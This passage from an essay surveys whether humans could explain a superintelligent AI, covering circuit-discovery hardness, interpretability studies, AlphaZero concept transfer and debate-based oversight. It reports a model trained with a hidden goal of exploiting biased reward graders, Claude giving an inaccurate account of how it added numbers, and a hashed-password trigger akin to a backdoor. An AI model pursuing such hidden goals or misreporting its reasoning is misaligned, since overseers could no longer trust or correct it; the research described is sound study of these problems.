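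A time limit makes a mind easier to analyse. If it has to answer every question within a trillion steps, we can find its answer to a particular question by running it for that long. Finding out whether any question at all would get a certain answer takes much more computation, because the obvious method is to try every question. There are about 10^2,408 possible messages of 1,000 characters, if each character takes eight bits.

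Rice's theorem no longer applies here, so the remaining problem is computing time. Computer scientists usually call a method fast if its time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Thousands of important problems are *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast method for any one of them would give fast methods for a huge class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most experts believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

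### Searching a network for circuits

Researchers who study trained neural networks often look for *circuits*, small parts of a network that each account for one of its behaviours. A network with N neurons has 2^N possible subsets of neurons. For 31 neurons that is about two billion, which a computer can search, but for 300 it is about 2 × 10^90, which is far too many.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether a cleverer search could avoid this explosion. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, networks in which each layer of neurons passes numbers to the next. Large language models contain such networks, so the results also apply to neuron-by-neuron searches in them. Adolfi and colleagues defined a series of exact questions about circuits and worked out how hard each one is, both for known inputs and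 for every possible input:

| What the researcher looks for | Known inputs | All possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A small circuit that reproduces the behaviour on its own | Hard | Harder still |
| A few neurons whose removal changes the output | Hard | Hard |
| A few neurons that change the output when held at a fixed value | Hard | Hard |
| A few neurons that carry the output over when copied from another run | Hard | Hard |
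| A small set of neurons that overlaps every circuit sufficient for the behaviour | Hard | Hard |
| Whether the output survives the loss of any k neurons from a chosen set | Hard, but manageable if the set is small | Hard, but manageable if the set and the number of inputs to the network are small |
| Neurons that respond to one set of examples and not to another | Fast | Not applicable or open |
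| A circuit that reproduces the behaviour and has at least one neuron it can't lose | Fast | Open |

"Hard" here means NP-hard, or the equivalent for questions whose "no" answers are easy to check. Finding a small circuit that works for all inputs is harder still, because the researcher has to search for a circuit and, for each candidate, search for an input on which it fails. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look right on a set of test inputs often fail on others.

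Limiting the search to shallow networks or very small circuits mostly doesn't make it easy. Finding a small sufficient circuit stays hard, in a related technical sense, even if the number of layers, the number of inputs and outputs, the size of the weights and the size of the circuit are all kept small. Searching for 10 neurons out of 1,000 by trial and error means trying up to about 2.6 × 10^23 combinations. An eleventh neuron multiplies that number by 90, and a twelfth multiplies it again by about 82.

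Settling for an approximate answer doesn't help much either. Adolfi and colleagues considered methods that find a circuit at most a fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest, methods that can get arbitrarily close to the smallest size given more computing time, and three kinds of method that may occasionally fail by chance. They showed that, under standard assumptions, none of these can be fast for most of the hard questions. Even counting the circuits that qualify is hard, so researchers can't easily tell whether a random search is likely to find one.

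The last row of the table covers an easier goal, finding a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one essential neuron. A researcher can list the neurons and remove the first half. If the rest still reproduces the behaviour, the researcher removes more, and otherwise puts some back. Each test halves the number of candidates, so finding a neuron whose removal breaks the behaviour takes about 10 tests in a network of 1,024 neurons. The circuit that remains may still contain hundreds of neurons that do nothing useful.

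Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular automatic method, which deletes parts of a network one at a time, already does something close to this. The method is fast, so it probably isn't solving the hard problem. They also point out that researchers can translate many of the hard questions about known inputs into logic puzzles, which existing solvers often handle well in practice.

### Circuits with guarantees

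Two studies from 2026 show that researchers can get some guarantees despite these results. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) looks for circuits that provably behave like the full network on every input in a region, such as every image that differs from a given one by at most a small amount in each pixel. Testing examples can't establish this, because the region contains infinitely many images.

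Their method joins the network and a copy of the candidate circuit so that both receive the same image. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. Starting from the full network, the method removes one part at a time and puts it back unless the verifier succeeds. Hadad and colleagues compared this with a version that only tested the circuit on sample images. The parts were either neurons or filters, which are small pattern detectors that a network slides across an image:

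| Task | Parts in the network | Average circuit, tested | Average circuit, proven | Tested circuits that held throughout the region | Average time for a proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |
| Reading handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Recognising traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
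| Recognising objects in small photos | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |

The sampling version took less than a second, but most of its circuits failed somewhere in the region. The proven circuits were only slightly larger and never failed there. This is good evidence that some trained networks have short explanations with guarantees, and that people can find them.

The regions were small, however. For the network that reads digits, each pixel could change by at most 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues raised that limit to 0.05, the average proven circuit grew from 16 of the network's 31 neurons to 29. The explanation was then almost the whole network, as Yampolskiy would expect when an explanation is required to be both exact and widely valid.

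Removing one part at a time can also leave a circuit that is larger than necessary. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, in which the network's output always equals x₂. Suppose a circuit has three parts, one that outputs x₂ and two that both output x₁, and the circuit outputs 1 when an odd number of its parts output 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel out, so the circuit's output equals x₂. If we remove only one copy, the output is wrong whenever x₁ is 1, so it looks as if the circuit needs all three parts. But if we remove both copies together, the part that outputs x₂ is enough by itself.

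Hadad and colleagues identified conditions under which this can't happen, and a slower method that calculates a minimum size for any valid circuit. In some runs on the digit network, the circuit they had found was exactly that size, so no smaller valid circuit existed. This doesn't contradict the hardness results, because the networks were tiny and the verifier sometimes ran out of time. Judging by its layer sizes, the largest network had about 270,000 parameters, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion. Hadad and colleagues say that verifiers can't yet handle the most advanced models but are improving quickly.

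Researchers can handle larger networks if they accept a weaker guarantee. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) studied whether a circuit depends on the particular examples used to find it. They worked with image networks and with GPT-2 Small, a language model with about 124 million parameters. Their method repeatedly deletes random examples, runs an ordinary circuit search on the rest, and keeps only the parts that almost every search includes.

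If each example has a 90 per cent chance of deletion and a part has to appear in more than 90 per cent of the searches, Anani and colleagues' formula guarantees that the part would stay in the circuit after any four changes to the examples. The guarantee holds with a level of statistical confidence that the researcher chooses. In one case, the method kept neurons that respond to a crocodile's teeth and dropped one that responds to birds. The circuits were also up to 80 per cent smaller than those from ordinary searches and often more accurate. But the method guarantees only that the search would give the same answer again, not that the answer correctly describes the network.

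### Hard problems and easy instances

A problem that is hard in general can still be easy in most of the cases people care about. Nobody knows a fast way to factorise every large number, but anyone can factorise a 1 followed by 300 zeros. The product of two secret 150-digit primes has about as many digits, and no one can factorise it in a reasonable time with any published method on an ordinary computer. Similarly, the hardness results for circuits show that difficult networks exist, but they don't show whether a particular superintelligence would be one.

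Training might produce networks with a helpful structure, such as separate parts that do separate jobs. Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing search methods often find circuits that are too large or that fail on new inputs. That evidence comes from networks whose developers mostly trained them to perform well, with no reward for being easy to analyse.

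People can also design a program to be easy to analyse. In 2009 a team led by Gerwin Klein completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. Rice's theorem didn't prevent this, because the team had to analyse only one program and had designed its 8,700 lines of code so that they could prove things about it. Nobody has done anything similar for a program with general intelligence, and even writing the specification would be hard.

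Programs that behave alike can be easy or hard to analyse, depending on how they were written. Imagine a program that behaves normally until a user types a long, random password. If the program contains the password, anyone who reads it can see which password triggers the change. But the programmer could instead store a 256-bit code that a standard scrambling function produces from the password, and have the program scramble whatever the user types and compare the codes. In practice, the two versions behave alike. A reader of the second version could understand every line and know that there is a secret password, but as far as anyone knows, they would need about 10^77 guesses to find one that works.

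Similarly, some versions of a superintelligence with given abilities might be easy to analyse and others practically impossible. Developers could look for an easy version and recognise it without solving the general problem. No theorem shows that every capable mind has an easy version, or that it would run as fast as the others.

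## What researchers have managed to explain in present AI systems

No theorem settles whether we can find explanations for the networks people build, but researchers can look for them. They can read every weight of a trained neural network and record every step of its computation, but they have no designer's diagram to check an explanation against. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to use a network's weights and activity to work out which algorithms it has learned.

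*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard for understanding how a network makes decisions. Someone meets it if they can use knowledge of the network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to do something else useful, such as control it more precisely. Sharkey and colleagues thought the field still had "considerable distance to cover" by this standard.

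### A network that adds by turning clock hands

One of the most complete explanations so far is of a one-layer transformer, a very small relative of the networks behind today's chatbots. Neel Nanda and colleagues present it in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They trained the network to add two whole numbers below 113 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, the answer to 100 + 50 is 37, as on a clock with 113 hours.

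The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it memorised these and failed on the rest. After much more training on the same sums, it began to get the others right too.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to represent each number as the positions of the hands on five clocks, each with one hand. On the first clock, the hand moves 14/113 of a turn for every unit, so the number 2 puts it at 28/113 of a turn. On the other four, the hand moves 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn per unit. The network stores each hand's position as the cosine and sine of its angle.

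To add two numbers, the network has to find where each hand would point after making both turns, one after the other. It does this with a rule from school trigonometry, and a similar one for sines:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

The network never has to subtract 113, because 113 units make a whole number of turns on every clock and leave the hand where it started. Finally, it scores each possible answer c by how closely c's hand lines up with the hand for the sum. On a clock that moves k parts of a turn per unit, the score is

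cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The network adds up each answer's scores from the five clocks and outputs the answer with the highest total. If the clocks count equally, the correct answer scores 5, because it lines up exactly on all of them. A single clock would not be reliable, because a wrong answer can score almost as much as the correct one. For 100 + 50, the correct answer is 37, but 50 scores 0.99 on the last clock. Over all five clocks, 50 scores only about 1.5, and 38 scores about −2.

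This formula accounts for about 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, predictions for unseen sums improved slightly, so most of the remaining 5 per cent seems to be noise. Removing one of the clocks made the predictions worse. Sharkey and colleagues point out that people might have solved the task with simple carries, and that researchers understood the network's method only in retrospect. People can therefore sometimes find and fully understand a method they wouldn't have thought of themselves.

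Later in 2023, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that similar networks can learn a different method, which finds the point halfway between the tips of the two hands. Doubling the angle of that point gives the angle of the sum. But if the hands point in opposite directions, that point is the centre of the clock and has no angle, so the network has to rely on its other clocks.

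Both kinds of network can get the sums right, so anyone who looked only at the answers could easily give the wrong explanation. In 2025, two years after the first explanation, Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that the two methods are versions of a single, more abstract one. Researchers were still revising their account of networks that do one kind of sum.

### Tracing a sentence through a large model

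A large language model is much harder to explain. It reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each of its neurons typically has several unrelated functions, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic therefore trained a second network to imitate these neurons using a much larger number of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often tell what a feature represents from the passages that activate it. The researchers then drew a graph of how the features influenced each other when the model predicted a particular token.

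In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their replacement network had 30 million features. In one test, they gave Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and Haiku correctly completed it with "Austin".

The graph showed two steps. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated others that push the model towards naming a capital city. The Texas features and the capital-naming features then together led to "Austin". A weaker route ran directly from Dallas to Austin, as if the model had partly memorised the answer.

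Lindsey and colleagues then tested this account by changing the activity of the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave words that weren't capitals. They also replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence of understanding, because they could say what the model would do if one of its steps were different.

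The method can also reveal things that talking to the model wouldn't. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happens when Claude adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimates the approximate size of the answer, and another computes its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. The model combines the two results to get 95. If someone asks how it got the answer, it describes the school method of carrying the 1, which it didn't use.

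Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model sometimes plans rhymes before writing a line. They had expected it to write one word at a time and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. Before it started a line that had to rhyme with "grab it", its features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

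The researchers also studied a model that another team had trained to pursue a hidden goal of scoring well with the automatic graders used in training, even where it had learned that they were biased. For example, the graders favoured chocolate in recipes. The features for these biases were active in every conversation with a user. When someone asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "chocolate", but the goal the researchers had detected contributed only a little to this answer. The answer came mostly from a separate route that responded to recipes in general.

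### What the tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their published examples a biased sample, because they chose cases where the method had worked. They say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The work is also slow. A trained person could usually get the overall picture from a graph in one to two hours, and checking it could take longer. Anthropic put the time at a few hours for prompts of only tens of words.

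Some of the gaps come from the replacement network. Ameisen and colleagues ran one in place of the original neurons in a smaller, 18-layer model, and it predicted the same next token as the original model for half of their test prompts. They had left out prompts where the model was very confident or wrong. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest replacement missed about 22 per cent of the activity it was meant to reproduce, by their measure. To study a particular prompt, they add the missing activity back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. When they gave the model a scrambled request for malicious software, nearly everything in the graph for the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not see what in the request had led the model to refuse.

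The graphs also don't explain why the model attends to some earlier words and not others. In one example, the model was given three options for the year the Second World War ended, and correctly chose B, 1945. The graph showed that the model had marked B as the correct option, but not the key step of how it had identified 1945 as the right year.

Even a good graph is usually too big to take in. After the researchers have removed the less important parts, it often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Ameisen and colleagues show what happens when they cut further, using a prompt that asks for an acronym. The completeness score is roughly how much of the influence on the graph's important nodes comes from features it includes:

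| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Yampolskiy expected this kind of trade-off between accuracy and comprehensibility. It is less severe than he suggests, since the smallest graph has about a ninth as many nodes as the largest but scores two-thirds as high. Still, even the largest of the four graphs is incomplete for this prompt.

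People also mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues checked their labels for addition features against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and found numerous mistakes. For example, they had labelled a feature "the answer ends in 5" when it actually represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They suspected that their labels were worse for vaguer subjects, such as the many kinds of refusal, where they had no such check.

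The replacement network might also reach the same answers as the original by a different method. When the researchers disturbed both networks in the same way, the effects one layer later were similar, scoring about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means the changes were in exactly the same direction. The differences grew with every further layer. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that finding nothing dangerous in a model with their method would be only weak evidence that the model was safe.

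### Thoughts that a model could put into words

Someone might be able to learn what a model is thinking without understanding its whole mechanism. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a model's activity that the model could report. They were inspired by a theory of the brain in which a small part of its activity is available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while most processing stays automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader who is aware of an image that pops into their head, but not of the circuits adjusting their posture.

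*Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a tool from Gurnee and colleagues. The lens measures how each pattern of activity affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts, and so picks out the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize". Gurnee and colleagues call the set of these patterns the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place the J-space in a band of layers in the middle of the model. The two neuroscientists had discussed the work with one of the researchers while it was in progress, and their questions led to some of the later findings, so their commentary is expert but not an independent replication.

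A list of concepts that a model could report is far easier to read than a graph with thousands of connections. But if the comparison with the brain holds, most of the processing happens outside the J-space. That could matter, since Claude 3.5 Haiku got its answer in the addition example by a route that it didn't report. The lens also identifies concepts by their effect on words, so if a superintelligence had a concept that no human word expresses, the lens might show a jumble of loosely related words, or nothing.

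### Networks that are easier to read

Developers can also try to make a network readable from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on computer code and forced most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

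One of the tasks was to close quoted text in the programming language Python with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. Gao and colleagues found a circuit for this with two neurons and a few other parts. One neuron detects quotation marks, and the other distinguishes single from double. A later layer finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, so the model writes the matching mark. Across their tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

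Another circuit tracks how deeply brackets are nested. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, whereas Turing's clerk would have counted them. Gao and colleagues predicted from this explanation that a lot of other text would dilute the average and make the model misjudge the depth, and they confirmed this by testing it. Ordinary test questions might never have revealed this mistake.

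The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they had chosen simple tasks. Their results show that some abilities can be built in a form that is much easier to analyse, but not that anyone could build a highly capable model this way with a reasonable amount of computing.

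### One task, several circuits

Programs can now do much of the search for circuits. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained an AI agent to look for them in GPT-2 Small. The agent starts with the 3,000 most promising of the model's roughly 32,000 connections. It removes some, checks how well the rest reproduce the model's predictions, and repeats this until it decides to stop.

Khadka trained the agent on 12 behaviours and then tested it on seven others, such as choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. After a little extra training on each new behaviour, the circuits it found had between 290 and 700 connections. They scored from 0.89 to 0.995 for reproducing the model's predictions, where 1 is a perfect match. Even without the extra training, its circuits contained 42 of the 44 components that earlier researchers had identified for six of the behaviours. But separate searches for each behaviour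 found smaller circuits with less computation. People also still have to work out what the several hundred connections in a circuit do.

A circuit may also explain less than it seems to. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux et al., 2025) found that a popular search method gave markedly different circuits when the prompts were paraphrased. The method may be unreliable, but *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) introduced a steadier one and concluded that the model itself uses different circuits for different phrasings.

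Researchers gave GPT-2 Small 1,000 prompts, such as "The book on the table", that required a singular or plural verb and followed several sentence patterns. For each prompt, they found a circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour fairly well, and they then compared the circuits. The patterns fell into two groups, and circuits shared many connections within a group but almost none across groups. Wu and colleagues found that circuits also depended on the sentence pattern in a second small model and in two other tasks. Training models with sparse weights, as Gao and colleagues did, didn't reliably prevent this dependence.

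Wu and colleagues argue that finding a complete circuit for a task may be infeasible because people can phrase the task in countless ways. Their results don't quite support this, since two groups of patterns might need only two explanations, which a person could easily learn. Feasibility depends on whether the number of groups levels off as researchers test more patterns, or keeps growing until the explanation is little more than a list of cases.

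Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, found something similar in Gemma-2-2b, a Google model with two billion parameters. Sun gave it ordinary addition problems with numbers of one to eight digits, which makes 64 combinations of lengths. The model's circuits for these fell into about five families. For example, it used its connections differently depending on whether the longer number came first. In some cases, swapping the numbers changed its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

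A person who understands addition knows that the order of the numbers makes no difference. Sun's results suggest that the model has no single method of adding, though some of its parts help with all 64 combinations. If so, neither we nor a far cleverer investigator could explain how it adds with one short rule, because it doesn't follow one.

Explanations can also fail outside the data used to find them. Anani and colleagues warn that a circuit found with photographs of crocodiles on land may work poorly for crocodiles in water or in cartoons. They cite work by Dan Friedman and colleagues, where explanations that looked accurate on the original data didn't carry over to new data. Someone who trusted such an explanation would be most likely to go wrong in an unfamiliar situation, where they would need it most.

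### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Researchers usually choose tasks they understand well, because otherwise they could hardly tell whether a circuit makes sense. An ordinary adult can do almost all the tasks in the studies above, such as naming a capital or matching a verb to its subject. These studies show that people can recognise ideas they already know in an unfamiliar system, but they don't test whether people could learn an idea that only the system has.

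In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues tested this with AlphaZero, which plays chess better than any human. They compared AlphaZero's internal activity along lines of play it selected with that along lines it evaluated but did not select. They treated any pattern that consistently distinguished the two as a candidate concept.

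They then kept only the candidates that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of games between strong human players, and that could be taught to another AI. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and checked whether that version chose better moves in new positions. These two requirements eliminated most candidates.

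Four leading grandmasters took part in the experiment. They first looked for the best moves in a set of positions without help, then studied positions along with AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than they had at the start, by about 6 to 42 percentage points.

This is the most direct evidence we have that people can learn something new to them from the inside of a superhuman system. But the study was small. Each player had only about a dozen positions to solve at each stage, so the smallest gain was one extra correct move. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so practice could account for some of the improvement. Even at the end, the players missed many of the moves.

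The grandmasters also saw only concepts that the weaker AI could learn. This made success more likely, and it means the study can't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond people. The players learned from examples, without an explanation in words, so they may have developed a feeling for the right move without knowing why it works. They could apply what they learned to new positions, which is a kind of understanding, but less than Deutsch means by grasping an explanation.

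### From these networks to a superintelligence

A superintelligence could be much harder to explain than any of these systems. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a small model for its time, yet its developers found a satisfying explanation of how it handled only about a quarter of the short prompts they tried. A larger replacement network imitated the model more accurately but split ideas into narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with the word "during" and found no feature active for all of them. Lindsey and colleagues expect the mechanisms of more capable models to be harder to guess in advance.

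But more capable systems can also be simpler to describe. While Nanda's network was only memorising, the best description of it was probably a list of sums. Once it had learned to add, five clocks were enough to describe its method. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, so Haiku relies less on separate machinery for English, French and Chinese. Sun's model uses several methods for addition and is unreliable, whereas a better model might use only one. A superintelligence might likewise rely on fewer special cases and broader principles than today's models, but it could still have an enormous number of principles, and people might lack the concepts to grasp them.

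Researchers also don't know how much of the current difficulty is due to their tools. Lindsey and colleagues call their results a lower bound on how useful such methods can be, and a better method might explain many of the prompts they couldn't. But researchers have mostly published examples that worked, on tasks they picked, so the published results may make the methods look better than they are.

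Researchers could get better evidence by applying one method to a series of increasingly capable models, with prompts chosen at random, and measuring how much of each model's behaviour people can explain. The studies so far can't be combined to show how that amount changes with capability, because they used different models, methods and standards for what counts as an explanation.

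## What the analysis would cost and how much of it machines could do

Under the argument from universality, a person has as much time as they need to follow a mind. We can estimate how much time they would need for a model already in use.

### Working out one token by hand

Anyone can download Mistral Large 4, a language model whose French developer published its weights on 29 October 2026. According to Mistral (2026), it has 1.05 trillion weights, of which 52 billion are active for each token. The rest are not used for that token because the model is a *mixture of experts*, a network divided into specialised parts. Each step uses four of 128 such parts, plus one that is always active (news.at, *Mistral Large 4*).

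Suppose that producing a token takes two operations per active weight, one to multiply the weight by an incoming number and one to add the result to a running total. That comes to 104 billion operations per token. Suppose also that the model produces 50 tokens a second, and that a person does one operation a second without sleeping or making mistakes.

| Task | Time needed |
|---|---|
| One person works out one token | about 3,300 years |
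| One person reads every weight once, at one a second | about 33,000 years |
| A million people share the work on one token perfectly | about 29 hours |
| One person follows one second of the model's output | about 165,000 years |

The slowdown factor for tracing this model by hand is therefore

k = 50 × 104 billion ≈ 5 × 10^12

Most of these assumptions make the clerk's task look easier than it would be. Few people can multiply two three-digit numbers in a second, and if each operation took 30 seconds, k would be about 1.6 × 10^14. The count also leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. A million people couldn't share the work perfectly either, because each layer of the network depends on the results of the one before, so many of them would often be waiting.

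On the original assumptions, a million people could trace an answer of 1,000 tokens in a little over three years, but they would learn only which tokens came out.

Aaronson's guess for k, 10^20, is about 20 million times larger. If a clerk does one operation a second, it corresponds to a mind that does 10^20 operations a second. A leading AI chip does roughly 10^15, so about 100,000 chips could run such a mind, and companies already have clusters of that size. The guess is therefore reasonable for tracing a mind that fills one large data centre.

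### Ten bits a second

People also need time to take in the results of the tracing. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that human thought and behaviour run at about 10 bits a second. One of their examples is an expert typist who copies 120 words a minute, or about ten letters a second. Each letter carries only about one bit of information because English is so predictable.

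Tasks that don't depend on quick fingers gave similar figures. A record holder at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded studied the scrambled cube for about 5.5 seconds first. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in about 12 bits a second. Rates for other tasks ranged from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that the measure counts only differences that change the outcome of the task, so a typist who hits the same key harder conveys no extra information.

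Someone who took in 10 bits a second for 16 hours a day would take in about 17 billion bits over 80 years. Mistral Large 4's weights, at 16 bits each, total about 17 trillion bits, so a person who did nothing else could take in about a thousandth of the model in a lifetime. An explanation that someone could absorb in a 40-hour week at that rate would have to be more than ten million times smaller than the model.

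The figure of 10 bits is disputed. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they believe carries most of a person's information. The objection matters less here than in neuroscience, because analysing a machine is mostly deliberate thought. Even if the true rate were four times higher, a person could take in only four thousandths of the model.

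Charts are a more useful exception. Zheng and Meister estimate that our senses gather about a billion bits a second, which the brain reduces to the few we act on, and a good chart makes use of this reduction. If a million plotted points lie on a circle, a person can see that at a glance, without reading the coordinates. But this works only for patterns our eyes are good at finding, so someone has to turn the data into such a pattern first.

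### What remains when computers do the tracing

Nobody has to trace a model by hand, because the computer running it already carries out every operation. At 50 tokens a second, a computer running Mistral Large 4 takes a fiftieth of a second to do the work that would take the clerk 3,300 years. Computers can also store the results, test what happens when a weight changes, and search for circuits.

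People would still have to choose the questions, decide whether to believe the answers, and understand them. They could delegate much of the choosing to computers, but not the understanding, because then only the computers would understand the superintelligence. It is less obvious how much work people would have to do before believing an answer, but computer scientists have found some methods that require surprisingly little.

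### Checking an answer without finding it

Suppose we want to colour a map of 100 countries in three colours so that no two neighbours match. There are 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, ways to assign the colours, and nobody knows a fast method that works for every map. But if a superintelligence gave us a colouring, we could check it by looking at each border. If every country is in one piece and countries that meet only at a point don't count as neighbours, there are at most 294 pairs of neighbours to check.

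Computer scientists call such a colouring a *certificate*. The class NP consists of the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a certificate that is quick to check, even if it is hard to find. A mathematical proof with every step written out is also a certificate. Aaronson describes a 1956 letter in which Gödel asked John von Neumann how quickly a machine could find out whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. If the symbols are binary and n is 1,000, there are about 2^1000 candidates to try, though each takes almost no time to check. Gödel saw that a fast way to find proofs would let machines replace mathematicians' mental effort on yes-or-no questions.

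There is no known kind of certificate that could always give a short proof that a map has no three-colouring. Certificates also work only for exact questions. A superintelligence could prove that a bridge design satisfies certain equations, but it couldn't give us a certificate that building the bridge is a good idea.

A person who can ask questions can check much more than one who only reads. Suppose we have diagrams of two social networks, each with 10,000 unnamed members. Merlin, a wizard with unlimited computing power whom nobody trusts, claims that the networks have different structures, so that no way of pairing up their members makes all the friendships match. King Arthur can't try every pairing, because the number of pairings has more than 35,000 digits. Instead, they do this:

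1. Arthur secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks.
2. He shuffles its members and sends Merlin the new diagram.
3. Merlin names the network it came from.
4. They repeat this 20 times.

If the networks differ in structure, Merlin can always answer correctly. If they have the same structure, the shuffled diagram gives no clue to which one Arthur chose, so Merlin has to guess. The chance that he guesses correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. Arthur relies on his coin being fair and hidden from Merlin. As Aaronson notes, a Merlin who could peer into Arthur's study would pass the test even if his claim was false.

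Arthur can also check an enormous sum, by a method that a tiny one can illustrate. Suppose g(x, y) = x + 2y + 3xy, and we add up its values for every case in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The total is 9, but Merlin claims that it is 10. Arthur asks him for a formula, in terms of x alone, for the sum over both values of y. The correct formula is 5x + 2, but Merlin can't send it, because its values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 7, which add up to 9. He sends 6x + 2 instead. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so if Arthur picks a large number at random for x, he will almost certainly find that Merlin's formula is wrong there. When x is 47, for example, it gives 284 instead of 237.

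With 100 variables there would be about 10^30 cases, too many for Arthur to work out the correct value himself. But he can treat Merlin's value as a new claim about a sum over the other 99 variables and test it in the same way. A false claim almost always forces Merlin to make another false claim in the next round. After 100 rounds nothing is left to add up, so Arthur can expose the last false claim by calculating g once.

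Carsten Lund and colleagues introduced this method around 1990, and Adi Shamir soon used it to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems whose answers Arthur can check through such exchanges in a reasonable time. PSPACE is the class that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, such as working out who would win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size, if both sides played perfectly. So a person with modest abilities can check answers they could never have found. But Merlin has unlimited computing power in the theorem, and a real superintelligence might be unable to work out the replies an honest Merlin would give.

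### Two AI systems and a human judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed letting two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, because they hoped it would be harder to defend a lie than to expose one. In an early experiment, a simple program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59 per cent of the time with random pixels and 89 per cent of the time when two debaters, one arguing for a wrong digit, took turns choosing the pixels.

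Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge has to read. One debater writes down the result of every elementary step of a computation. The other either accepts this record or points to a step that doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge checks only that step. If the computation has s steps, the judge reads about

log₂ s + 3 bits

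The logarithm is the number of bits needed to specify the step's position, and the other three are the step's result and its two inputs.

If each arithmetic operation takes about 1,000 elementary steps, one token from Mistral Large 4 takes about 10^14 steps, and the judge reads about 50 bits. At 10 bits a second that takes five seconds, compared with 3,300 years for the clerk. The critic could find any error by rerunning the program, so it wouldn't need to be very clever. The judge does need to know how the steps are connected, and learns only that the program produces this token.

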